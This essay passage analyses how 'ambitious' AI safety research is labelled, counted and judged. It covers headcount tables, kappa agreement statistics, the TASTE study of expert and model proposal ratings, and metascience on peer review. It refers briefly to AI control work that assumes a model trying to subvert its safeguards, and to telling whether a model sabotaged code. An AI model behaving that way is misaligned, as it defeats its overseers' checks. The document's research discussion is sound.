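The target case doesn't line up with the marks either. Control is labelled worst case and gets five noes, while asymptotic guarantees is labelled pessimistic and gets three yeses. The label mostly describes how hostile an AI the researchers prepare for, rather than how capable it is. Control researchers assume the most hostile case, a model actively trying to subvert its safeguards, but the review's entry limits this to "early transformative AIs". Preparing for a hostile AI of limited ability is a different sort of ambition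 from preparing for one of unlimited ability, and none of the five criteria measures it.

Arb Research may have given asymptotic guarantees the lower label because the proofs rely on assumptions about training. But it labels debate, the training method that many of those proofs concern, as worst case in a separate entry. Both entries list the same paper, a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A funder who paid only for worst-case research would support debate but turn down the attempt to prove that it works.

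### How many people do ambitious research?

Adding up the FTE estimates gives the size of "ambitious research" under each criterion. The totals exclude agent foundations because *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives no estimate for it.

| Criterion | FTEs with a clear yes | FTEs if every unclear mark were a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental problem | 120–278 | 130–378 |
| Complete understanding | 151–310 | 161–360 |
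| Mathematics | 29–173 | 29–173 |
| Higher assurance | 129–373 | 180–478 |
| Superintelligence | 15–118 | 130–378 |
| All five | 1–10 | 11–60 |

The ranges are wide because each runs from the sum of all the low estimates to the sum of all the high ones. Even so, the range of clear yeses for superintelligence doesn't overlap with the ranges for fundamental problems, understanding or assurance, so uncertain headcounts can't explain that difference.

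Reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a network's algorithms in full, accounts for most of the higher-assurance total. It has 100 to 200 FTEs, while heuristic explanations, asymptotic guarantees, brain-like AGI safety and the learning-theoretic agenda have at most 28 combined. Any criterion that includes reverse engineering therefore covers at least 100 FTEs. Without it, the higher-assurance total would be 29 to 173, the same as for mathematics.

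Changing the marks for superintelligence from unclear to yes raises that total from 15–118 to 130–378 people, and most of the increase again comes from reverse engineering. The same headcounts could therefore support either side of the dispute over whether "almost nobody" or a few hundred people work directly on aligning superintelligence, depending on how the unclear agendas are marked.

A single agenda can also include both ambitious and less ambitious work. Braun considered only some mechanistic interpretability ambitious. The review names him under reverse engineering, and that entry's 33 papers and posts include a method he helped develop for splitting a network's parameters into separate mechanisms, as well as a study of how language models use trigonometry to add. If only half of the entry's FTEs go to work that is ambitious in his sense, the total for fundamental problems falls to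 between 70 and 178.

Braun's claim about the median researcher holds up fairly well despite these shifting totals. The largest entry in the review is iterative alignment, the ordinary work of adjusting models by optimising their outputs, which would get five noes. Arb Research puts it at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". The most generous case for ambition counts every agenda with a yes under any criterion, using high estimates for those agendas and low estimates for the others. That gives 478 ambitious FTEs, against 45 in the three agendas with five noes and at least 500 in iterative alignment. The ambitious share is therefore at most 47 per cent, so the median researcher in these entries doesn't work on an ambitious agenda by any of the criteria. Agent foundations would need more than 67 FTEs to change that, and its entry lists only eight people.

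Including the other agendas in the review could change the figure, though several of the large ones, such as safeguards and red teaming (over 100 FTEs each), would probably lower it. A more serious objection is that many people in iterative alignment are the companies' ordinary post-training staff. Anyone who doesn't count them as safety researchers will get a different median, which again raises Pfau's question about who the median safety researcher is.

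### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which measured the agreement between two readers in the opening section, can also measure the agreement between two criteria. Take complete understanding and mathematics, and count "unclear" as a no. Understanding picks three agendas and mathematics picks six. They have one pick in common, heuristic explanations, and they both reject four. They therefore agree on five agendas out of twelve:

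observed = 5/12 ≈ 0.42

If each criterion had made the same number of picks at random, the expected agreement would be

chance = (3/12 × 6/12) + (9/12 × 6/12) = 0.50

and so

κ = (0.42 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ −0.17

A negative kappa means the two criteria agree less often than they would by chance. Counting singular learning theory as meeting the understanding criterion raises kappa to exactly 0. So two funders could both promise to support ambitious research, one meaning complete understanding and the other mathematics, and end up with portfolios that have almost nothing in common.

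The twelve agendas are a small, non-random sample. If they were part of a list of 70 and both criteria rejected the other 58, the criteria would agree on 63 of the 70, or 90 per cent, but kappa would still be only about 0.18.

Other pairs of criteria agree more closely. Mathematics and higher assurance have a kappa of 0.67, which fits the grantmaker's reason for valuing mathematics. They differ on only two agendas, reverse engineering and agent foundations. Kappa could range from 0.33 to 0.83, depending on how one settles the three unclear marks for assurance.

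The unclear marks matter even more when comparing the fundamental-problems and superintelligence criteria. If those marks count as no, kappa is 0.35. If they all count as yes, the same eight agendas meet both criteria and kappa is 1. So whether these are two ideas of ambition or one depends on four disputed judgements: whether guaranteed-safe AI would solve a fundamental problem, and whether asymptotic guarantees, singular learning theory and reverse engineering would still work for superintelligence.

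### How reliable are the labels?

Researchers sometimes disagree with how their own agendas are labelled. Alex Altair, who leads an agent foundations group called Dovetail, corrected his group's entry in the 2024 edition. Arb Research had labelled it "worst case", but he said this was definitely wrong and suggested "pessimistic". He replaced the estimate of 1 to 10 FTEs with an average of 2 over the year. He also removed one of the standard problems the entry said his work could help with, and explained that the group hoped to clarify most of the others rather than solve them.

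Arb Research accepted the corrections. In the 2025 edition, Altair appears in a broader entry for agent foundations, which is labelled worst case. That label may well be right for the other people in the entry, but readers can no longer distinguish his group from theirs. His correction to the headcount also shows how imprecise a range of 1 to 10 is. Four agendas in the table have an upper bound ten times the lower bound, and guaranteed-safe AI accounts for 100 of the 118 FTEs in the upper bound for superintelligence.

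The figure for pragmatic interpretability looks doubtful for another reason. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives 30 to 60 FTEs but only three papers, or 10 to 20 people per paper, compared with roughly one or two people for each of sparse coding's 44 papers and posts. The review also lists "other interpretability" with the same estimate of 30 to 60 and the same ten names in the same order. One entry was probably split into two without a recount. Some names also recur across the main table. Leo Gao appears under reverse engineering, sparse coding and chain-of-thought monitoring, so the totals may count part of his time more than once.

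A commenter found a different kind of mistake in the entry on AE Studio, a company that tests neglected alignment ideas. The entry gave invented titles for three of the company's papers, although the links led to real work, and the only critique it listed did not exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced these errors. The current version lists the right papers, but the commenter didn't know how many other entries had similar errors.

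Some of the headcounts are also out of date. The review listed 5 to 10 FTEs in asymptotic guarantees and 10 to 50 in the entry that includes singular learning theory. Resolution has since brought together leading researchers from both. If it reaches the low end of its staffing target, it alone will have more staff than the review's low estimate for all the mathematical agendas combined.

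## Whether experts can recognise ambitious research in advance

Arb Research could label agendas because the researchers working on them had already published something. A funder usually has to decide earlier, from a proposal of a few pages, and several people who replied to Braun doubted that anyone can judge ambition well at that stage.

Adam Shai was unsure what people mean by "ambitious" and suggested that it might be "a taste thing". Even in interpretability, he sometimes heard people call work ambitious when he did not find it all that ambitious. He could have meant that ambition is a matter of personal preference, in which case experts would have nothing to recognise. But researchers also speak of research taste, a skill at choosing problems and approaches that people learn largely by experience. If experts can recognise ambition through such a skill, they should agree about it more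 often than chance, and the work they pick should turn out better than the work they reject.

### The few people who could judge

Another commenter thought that ambitious proposals are often so hard to understand that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate them, even with a lot of effort. In the commenter's view, those people have strong opinions that tend to count against a proposal, and they are busy with directions of their own that they find more exciting. The 10 to 20 people the commenter would want to judge proposals are the same people they would want to do everything else in the field. The commenter was 80 per cent confident in this account, but admitted to never having been present for a funding decision on a project outside mainstream machine learning.

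Another commenter said that funders ask top interpretability researchers about far fewer proposals than they could handle. If so, part of the shortage is easy to fix, but producing more good judges is harder. Organisations have tried to recruit experienced scientists from other fields, but one commenter doubted that good taste in another field carries over much to alignment. MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, emphasised taste heavily until at least 2024. The same commenter thought this had failed because nobody had a good way to tell whether participants were improving.

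Experts also lack quick feedback on their judgments. A chess player finds out within hours whether a plan was sound, but someone who backs a direction for aligning superintelligence may wait ten years to find out whether it was a good choice. In the meantime, they learn mostly what colleagues think of it.

Shai was less worried about funders. He thought money was available for ambitious research but that the bar was higher, which seemed reasonable to him because such research is harder to do well. He regretted that people with ambitious programmes tend to have less experience, since people develop taste through experience. He suggested that people do good ambitious research themselves to show others what it looks like, which would also let funders compare a new proposal with something that had worked.

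Another objection, from a commenter, was that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people rule out interesting directions that they don't yet know how to scale. The commenter preferred to encourage creative and beautiful research, and linked to an example of each by the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. They expected such work to uncover more important phenomena in the long run. A funder who follows this advice at least doesn't have to forecast what superintelligence will be like. But people also disagree about what is beautiful, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team blamed some of its own poor choices on a liking for intellectually satisfying techniques.

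### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closest to testing whether safety experts agree. Its aim was to find out whether AI models can judge safety proposals, which required reliable human judgements to compare the models with.

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which new researchers spend four months on a safety project. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked out questions that could have prompted these proposals, and the researchers added some of their own. The model then wrote new proposals, which the researchers filtered down to three for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all.

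Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Since the two pairs never talked to each other, one pair's scores could serve as a check on the other's. Baig and colleagues counted how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of somebody in the other pair:

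| Judgements | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs of proposals | 77% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Discussion helped only when a researcher reported strong confidence. Across all judgements, agreement was no better after discussion than before.

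The final set includes only judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and only pairs of proposals that the researcher had scored at least two points apart. No proposal appears more than ten times. In most of the 92 pairs, the two proposals answered different questions, and often nobody outside the discussion had scored both. The 77 per cent figure is therefore an estimate that combines different people's scores. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83 per cent agreement.

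With two options, chance agreement is 0.5, so the estimate corresponds to

κ = (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

compared with 0.06 for the first row of the table. Experts can evidently agree about some proposals, at least once somebody has removed the ones they were unsure about or thought nearly equal. A funder can't remove those, and they may be most of the pile. The labels also depend heavily on a few people, since two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92.

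Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent somebody didn't know about earlier work. A funder could reduce both by giving reviewers more time. But 23 per cent came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new cases, and 21 per cent from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. More careful reading wouldn't settle those disagreements, and the same two causes explain much of the dispute over ambition. Ngo and Shah disagree about what engineering can achieve, and Braun and Shlegeris disagree about what a small chance of a large success is worth.

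### What the models scored

The highest-scoring AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, and the lowest scored 41 per cent. Someone guessing on 92 independent pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from chance.

Fable 5 chose correctly on 69 per cent (about 51) of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It made about 55 correct choices in total, so it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models were all told to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by it anyway. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

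Baig and colleagues found that newer models did not do better. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance even though they were among the best models at general agent tasks.

Readers of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* questioned the comparison with humans because the researchers had talked to each other before giving their final answers, while each model worked alone. One of the study's authors agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and that the models couldn't search the web. The reader doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough to form a considered opinion. A specialist with a whole day might do much better than 77 per cent,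 or might only become more confident in an existing view.

### Quality and ambition in TASTE

The researchers scored the proposals for quality. They were asked to imagine choosing projects for two fellows with four months and a computing budget. A score of 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher, and a 1 meant a typical idea from a language model. The source proposals covered AI control, scalable oversight and model organisms, so the 135 probably included nothing like Byrnes's work or singular learning theory. When the model polished the proposals, it also selected versions with an appropriate level of ambition, which would have removed some of the variation needed to study ambition.

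Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more tractable, meaning that two competent people were more likely to finish it in time. The researchers judging the proposals tended to prefer those the models rated as more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, and those rated as less tractable, so these experts did not favour the safe choice. This may be partly because they were instructed to penalise ideas that merely repeated published work and not to worry much if a project was slightly too long. Even the boldest proposals were also limited to what could be attempted in a four-month project.

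A direct test of Shai's suspicion would be inexpensive. One could give the same researchers proposals from all the disputed agendas, ask half of the researchers which proposals are ambitious and the other half which are good, and compare the agreement within each group. If they agreed much less about ambition than about quality, the suspicion would look right.

Even if experts agreed on which research is ambitious, they could be wrong. Before GPT-2, many AI researchers would have agreed that making language models bigger was a dull idea.

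### Transformative research

Science funders have faced this problem for longer, under other names. In *Enhancing Support of Transformative Research at the National Science Foundation* (2007), the US National Science Board defined transformative research as work driven by ideas that could radically change people's understanding of an important concept, or create a new paradigm or field. This is very close to Braun's definition, with "radically change" in place of "step change", and it is also hard to tell in advance which ideas qualify. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, soon began asking its reviewers to consider whether a proposal explored potentially transformative concepts.

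A related label is "high-risk, high-reward" research, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried to define in *Effective Policies to Foster High-Risk/High-Reward Research* (2021). The definition includes high novelty and a high risk of falling short, which reviewers can at least discuss. But it also refers to ambitious challenges, so using it to define "ambitious" would be circular.

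For *Transformative Research Is Not Easily Predicted* (2017), Sarah Gravem and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 78 ecologists about whether transformative research in their field can be recognised early. Most of this research had started with incremental goals, and people noticed its potential only later. Most of the ecologists thought transformative research was unpredictable and that funders should not prefer it to incremental research.

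If alignment is like ecology, a funder who supports only proposals with ambitious aims will miss most of the breakthroughs. That would be a problem for Braun's definition and would support Shah's defence of small steps. But Gravem's method is limited because it relied on scientists describing the origins of their successes many years later. Ecologists can also wait for discoveries, whereas Wentworth complains that alignment has particular problems that people must solve by a deadline, and that a field can produce many surprising discoveries without solving them.

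### Reviewers of the same proposals

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement about quality, as two scores for the same application were on average no closer than two scores for different applications. The reviewers also disagreed about how to turn strengths and weaknesses into a number, so two people who noticed the same faults could give quite different scores.

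But all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with each other. In *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (2021), Elena Erosheva, Patrícia Martinková and Carole Lee showed that measured agreement can fall to zero in a group like this even if the same reviewers agree reasonably well over the full range from bad to excellent. The TASTE results show the same pattern. Among confident judgements after discussion, agreement on proposals for the same question rose from 68 to 83 per cent when the scores had to differ by at least two points instead of one.

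Expert reviewers have some skill at predicting which projects will succeed, even among proposals good enough to fund. In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 projects funded by the NIH. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications, after adjusting for the applicants' records and institutions. But success here was measured by what other scientists cite, in a field where results usually arrive within a few years.

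### Reviewers and novelty

The commenter in Braun's thread feared that the few competent judges would favour their own directions. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016), reports an experiment that bears on this. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 research proposals on a disease to each of 142 expert evaluators, which gave 2,130 evaluations. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals.

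The reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, the opposite of what the commenter feared. Perhaps people see more faults in work they know well. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the reviewers marked down the most novel proposals, those combining medical topics that earlier papers had rarely or never combined.

Both effects could lower the score of an ambitious alignment proposal. The few people who can follow it work on closely related problems and may judge it harshly, and everyone may mark it down for being unusual. However, the evaluators in the experiment had no stake in a rival programme, and it is hard to keep authors anonymous in a field where a few dozen people know one another.

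Discussion may increase this caution while bringing evaluators closer to agreement. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues ran two experiments, involving 369 evaluators and 97 projects, in which evaluators saw scores supposedly given by others and could then change their own. They lowered their scores after seeing harsher ones by more than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. Baig and colleagues used discussion to increase agreement, which was sensible for building a test, but a funder looking for unpopular ideas might prefer to read the scores given before discussion.

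In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt studied the renewal of more than 100,000 NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including whether scientists had moved away from their earlier work. By every measure, riskier projects were less likely to be renewed. The penalty was larger for new investigators and in newer areas of research, which describes much of AI safety. The evidence is observational, so some of the risky projects may have gone worse in ways the data didn't capture.

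Automatic measures don't remove the bias either. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces TastyBench, a test that uses citation velocity as a stand-in for good choices of research. It fits a straight line to each paper's citation counts over successive periods and ranks papers by the slope. This requires no experts, but it favours work that other people can use at once. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) found in *Bias against novelty in science* that highly novel papers were more likely to end up among the most cited, but took longer to gain recognition.

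### Funding people for longer

If reviewers can't reliably pick ambitious projects, a funder can pick researchers instead and leave them alone for longer. Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied this approach in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds biologists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and is fairly forgiving at the first review. NIH grants are typically shorter and pay for a specified project.

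The study compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended on ordinary grants. After adjusting for earlier achievements, the Howard Hughes group published 39 per cent more papers and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect more hits and more flops if the scientists took more risks.

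Nobody assigned the scientists at random, so the institute may have spotted promise that the comparison didn't control for, and its investigators also had more money. A bigger problem for applying the result to AI safety is that these biologists already had excellent records, which made them much easier to judge than their next projects. If Shai is right that the people with ambitious programmes tend to have less experience, a funder would often be unable to judge either the proposal or the person. Wentworth's Alice, for example, had only a few months of failure to show, although Resolution's founders had strong records.

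Even weak judgement is worth using, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 ambitious proposals would succeed, and that reviewers correctly classify 77 per cent of the successes and 77 per cent of the failures. They approve about 8 of the 10 successes and 228 of the 990 failures, so 3.3 per cent of the approved projects succeed, compared with 1 per cent of all proposals. In the earlier expected-value comparison, an ambitious project with a 1 per cent chance of success was slightly better than an incremental one. At 3.3 per cent, it would be worth about four times as much as the incremental one. The reviewers would probably still feel that they couldn't recognise good proposals, because about 97 per cent of the projects they approved would fail.

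### What AI can already do

AI systems can already do some safety research whose results are easy to check. In the discussion of *TASTE*, a co-author gave the example of automated researchers that reduce alignment failures, where progress is measured by a clear-cut score that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. An agent can try something, see whether the score improves and try again.

AI is also good at designing experiments once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate coding agent carried out the experiments, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the result. Taste is scored by how much computing power a researcher needs, so matching an expert with half the computation counts as having twice the taste. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with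 the best expert attempt on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. With only eight problems, the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

Sherburn defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but TasteVal doesn't test the ability to pick problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had since taken the lead on TasteVal, but warned that the test might mostly measure experimental design and that leaked information might have raised the score. So AI can beat experts at working on a problem somebody else has chosen, while even the best model tested on TASTE barely beat chance at predicting which proposals safety researchers would prefer.

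In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, gives a reason to expect the split to last. It argues that alignment research is hard to automate where people can't easily check the results. An agent can't improve by trial and error without a trustworthy score, and its supervisors can't tell good work from work that only looks good. MATS met the same obstacle when it tried to teach taste to people.

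Automated research could still spread to harder problems. Replying to readers, one TASTE author was unsure whether taste learned on checkable problems would carry over to ones that are hard to check. The author argued that training a model to do well on one hard-to-check test probably doesn't transfer very well yet, because otherwise today's models would already be much better. Mowshowitz did not expect research taste to delay the automation of AI research for long.

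In December 2025, Baig and colleagues slipped two proposals written by a language model, picked from 40, into a real selection round for the Fellows Program. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and none of the selectors noticed that a machine had written them. If models can produce any number of proposals that look average to a busy expert, the few dozen people who can judge ambitious work will have much more to read.

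### Pedestrian as automatable

"Pedestrian" might therefore come to mean work that an AI agent could do by itself. This rule would be fairly reliable, since one could test it by giving the project to an agent. It would also fit some of Braun's examples. Agents do well on tasks that can be scored, such as slightly improving a sparse autoencoder, but nobody knows how to score a new idea about human social instincts.

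But the rule sorts research by how easily people can check it, not by how deep it is. ARC's matching sampling principle is among the most ambitious ideas in the field by every criterion considered so far, yet an AI system might prove part of it, because a computer can check a proof. Human judgement may be needed for years to tell whether a company's model sabotaged code or was only confused, even though that work is narrow and practical. The label would also go out of date quickly, since a project that counts as ambitious when a funder approves it could stop counting as ambitious by the time the researcher has hired a team.

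Automation would not make incremental work less valuable either. In the expected-value comparison, the incremental project was worth 0.008 points and the ambitious one 0.010. If agents could do the incremental project for a thirtieth of the price, the same money would buy 30 such projects worth 0.24 points in total, provided that there were 30 worth doing and that their benefits added up. A funder should then buy far more incremental research than before, while the people who used to do it look for problems that agents can't yet handle. Pfau thought newcomers should not be much more ambitious, but automation may leave them less choice, and they will have lost the small projects on which researchers used to develop their taste.
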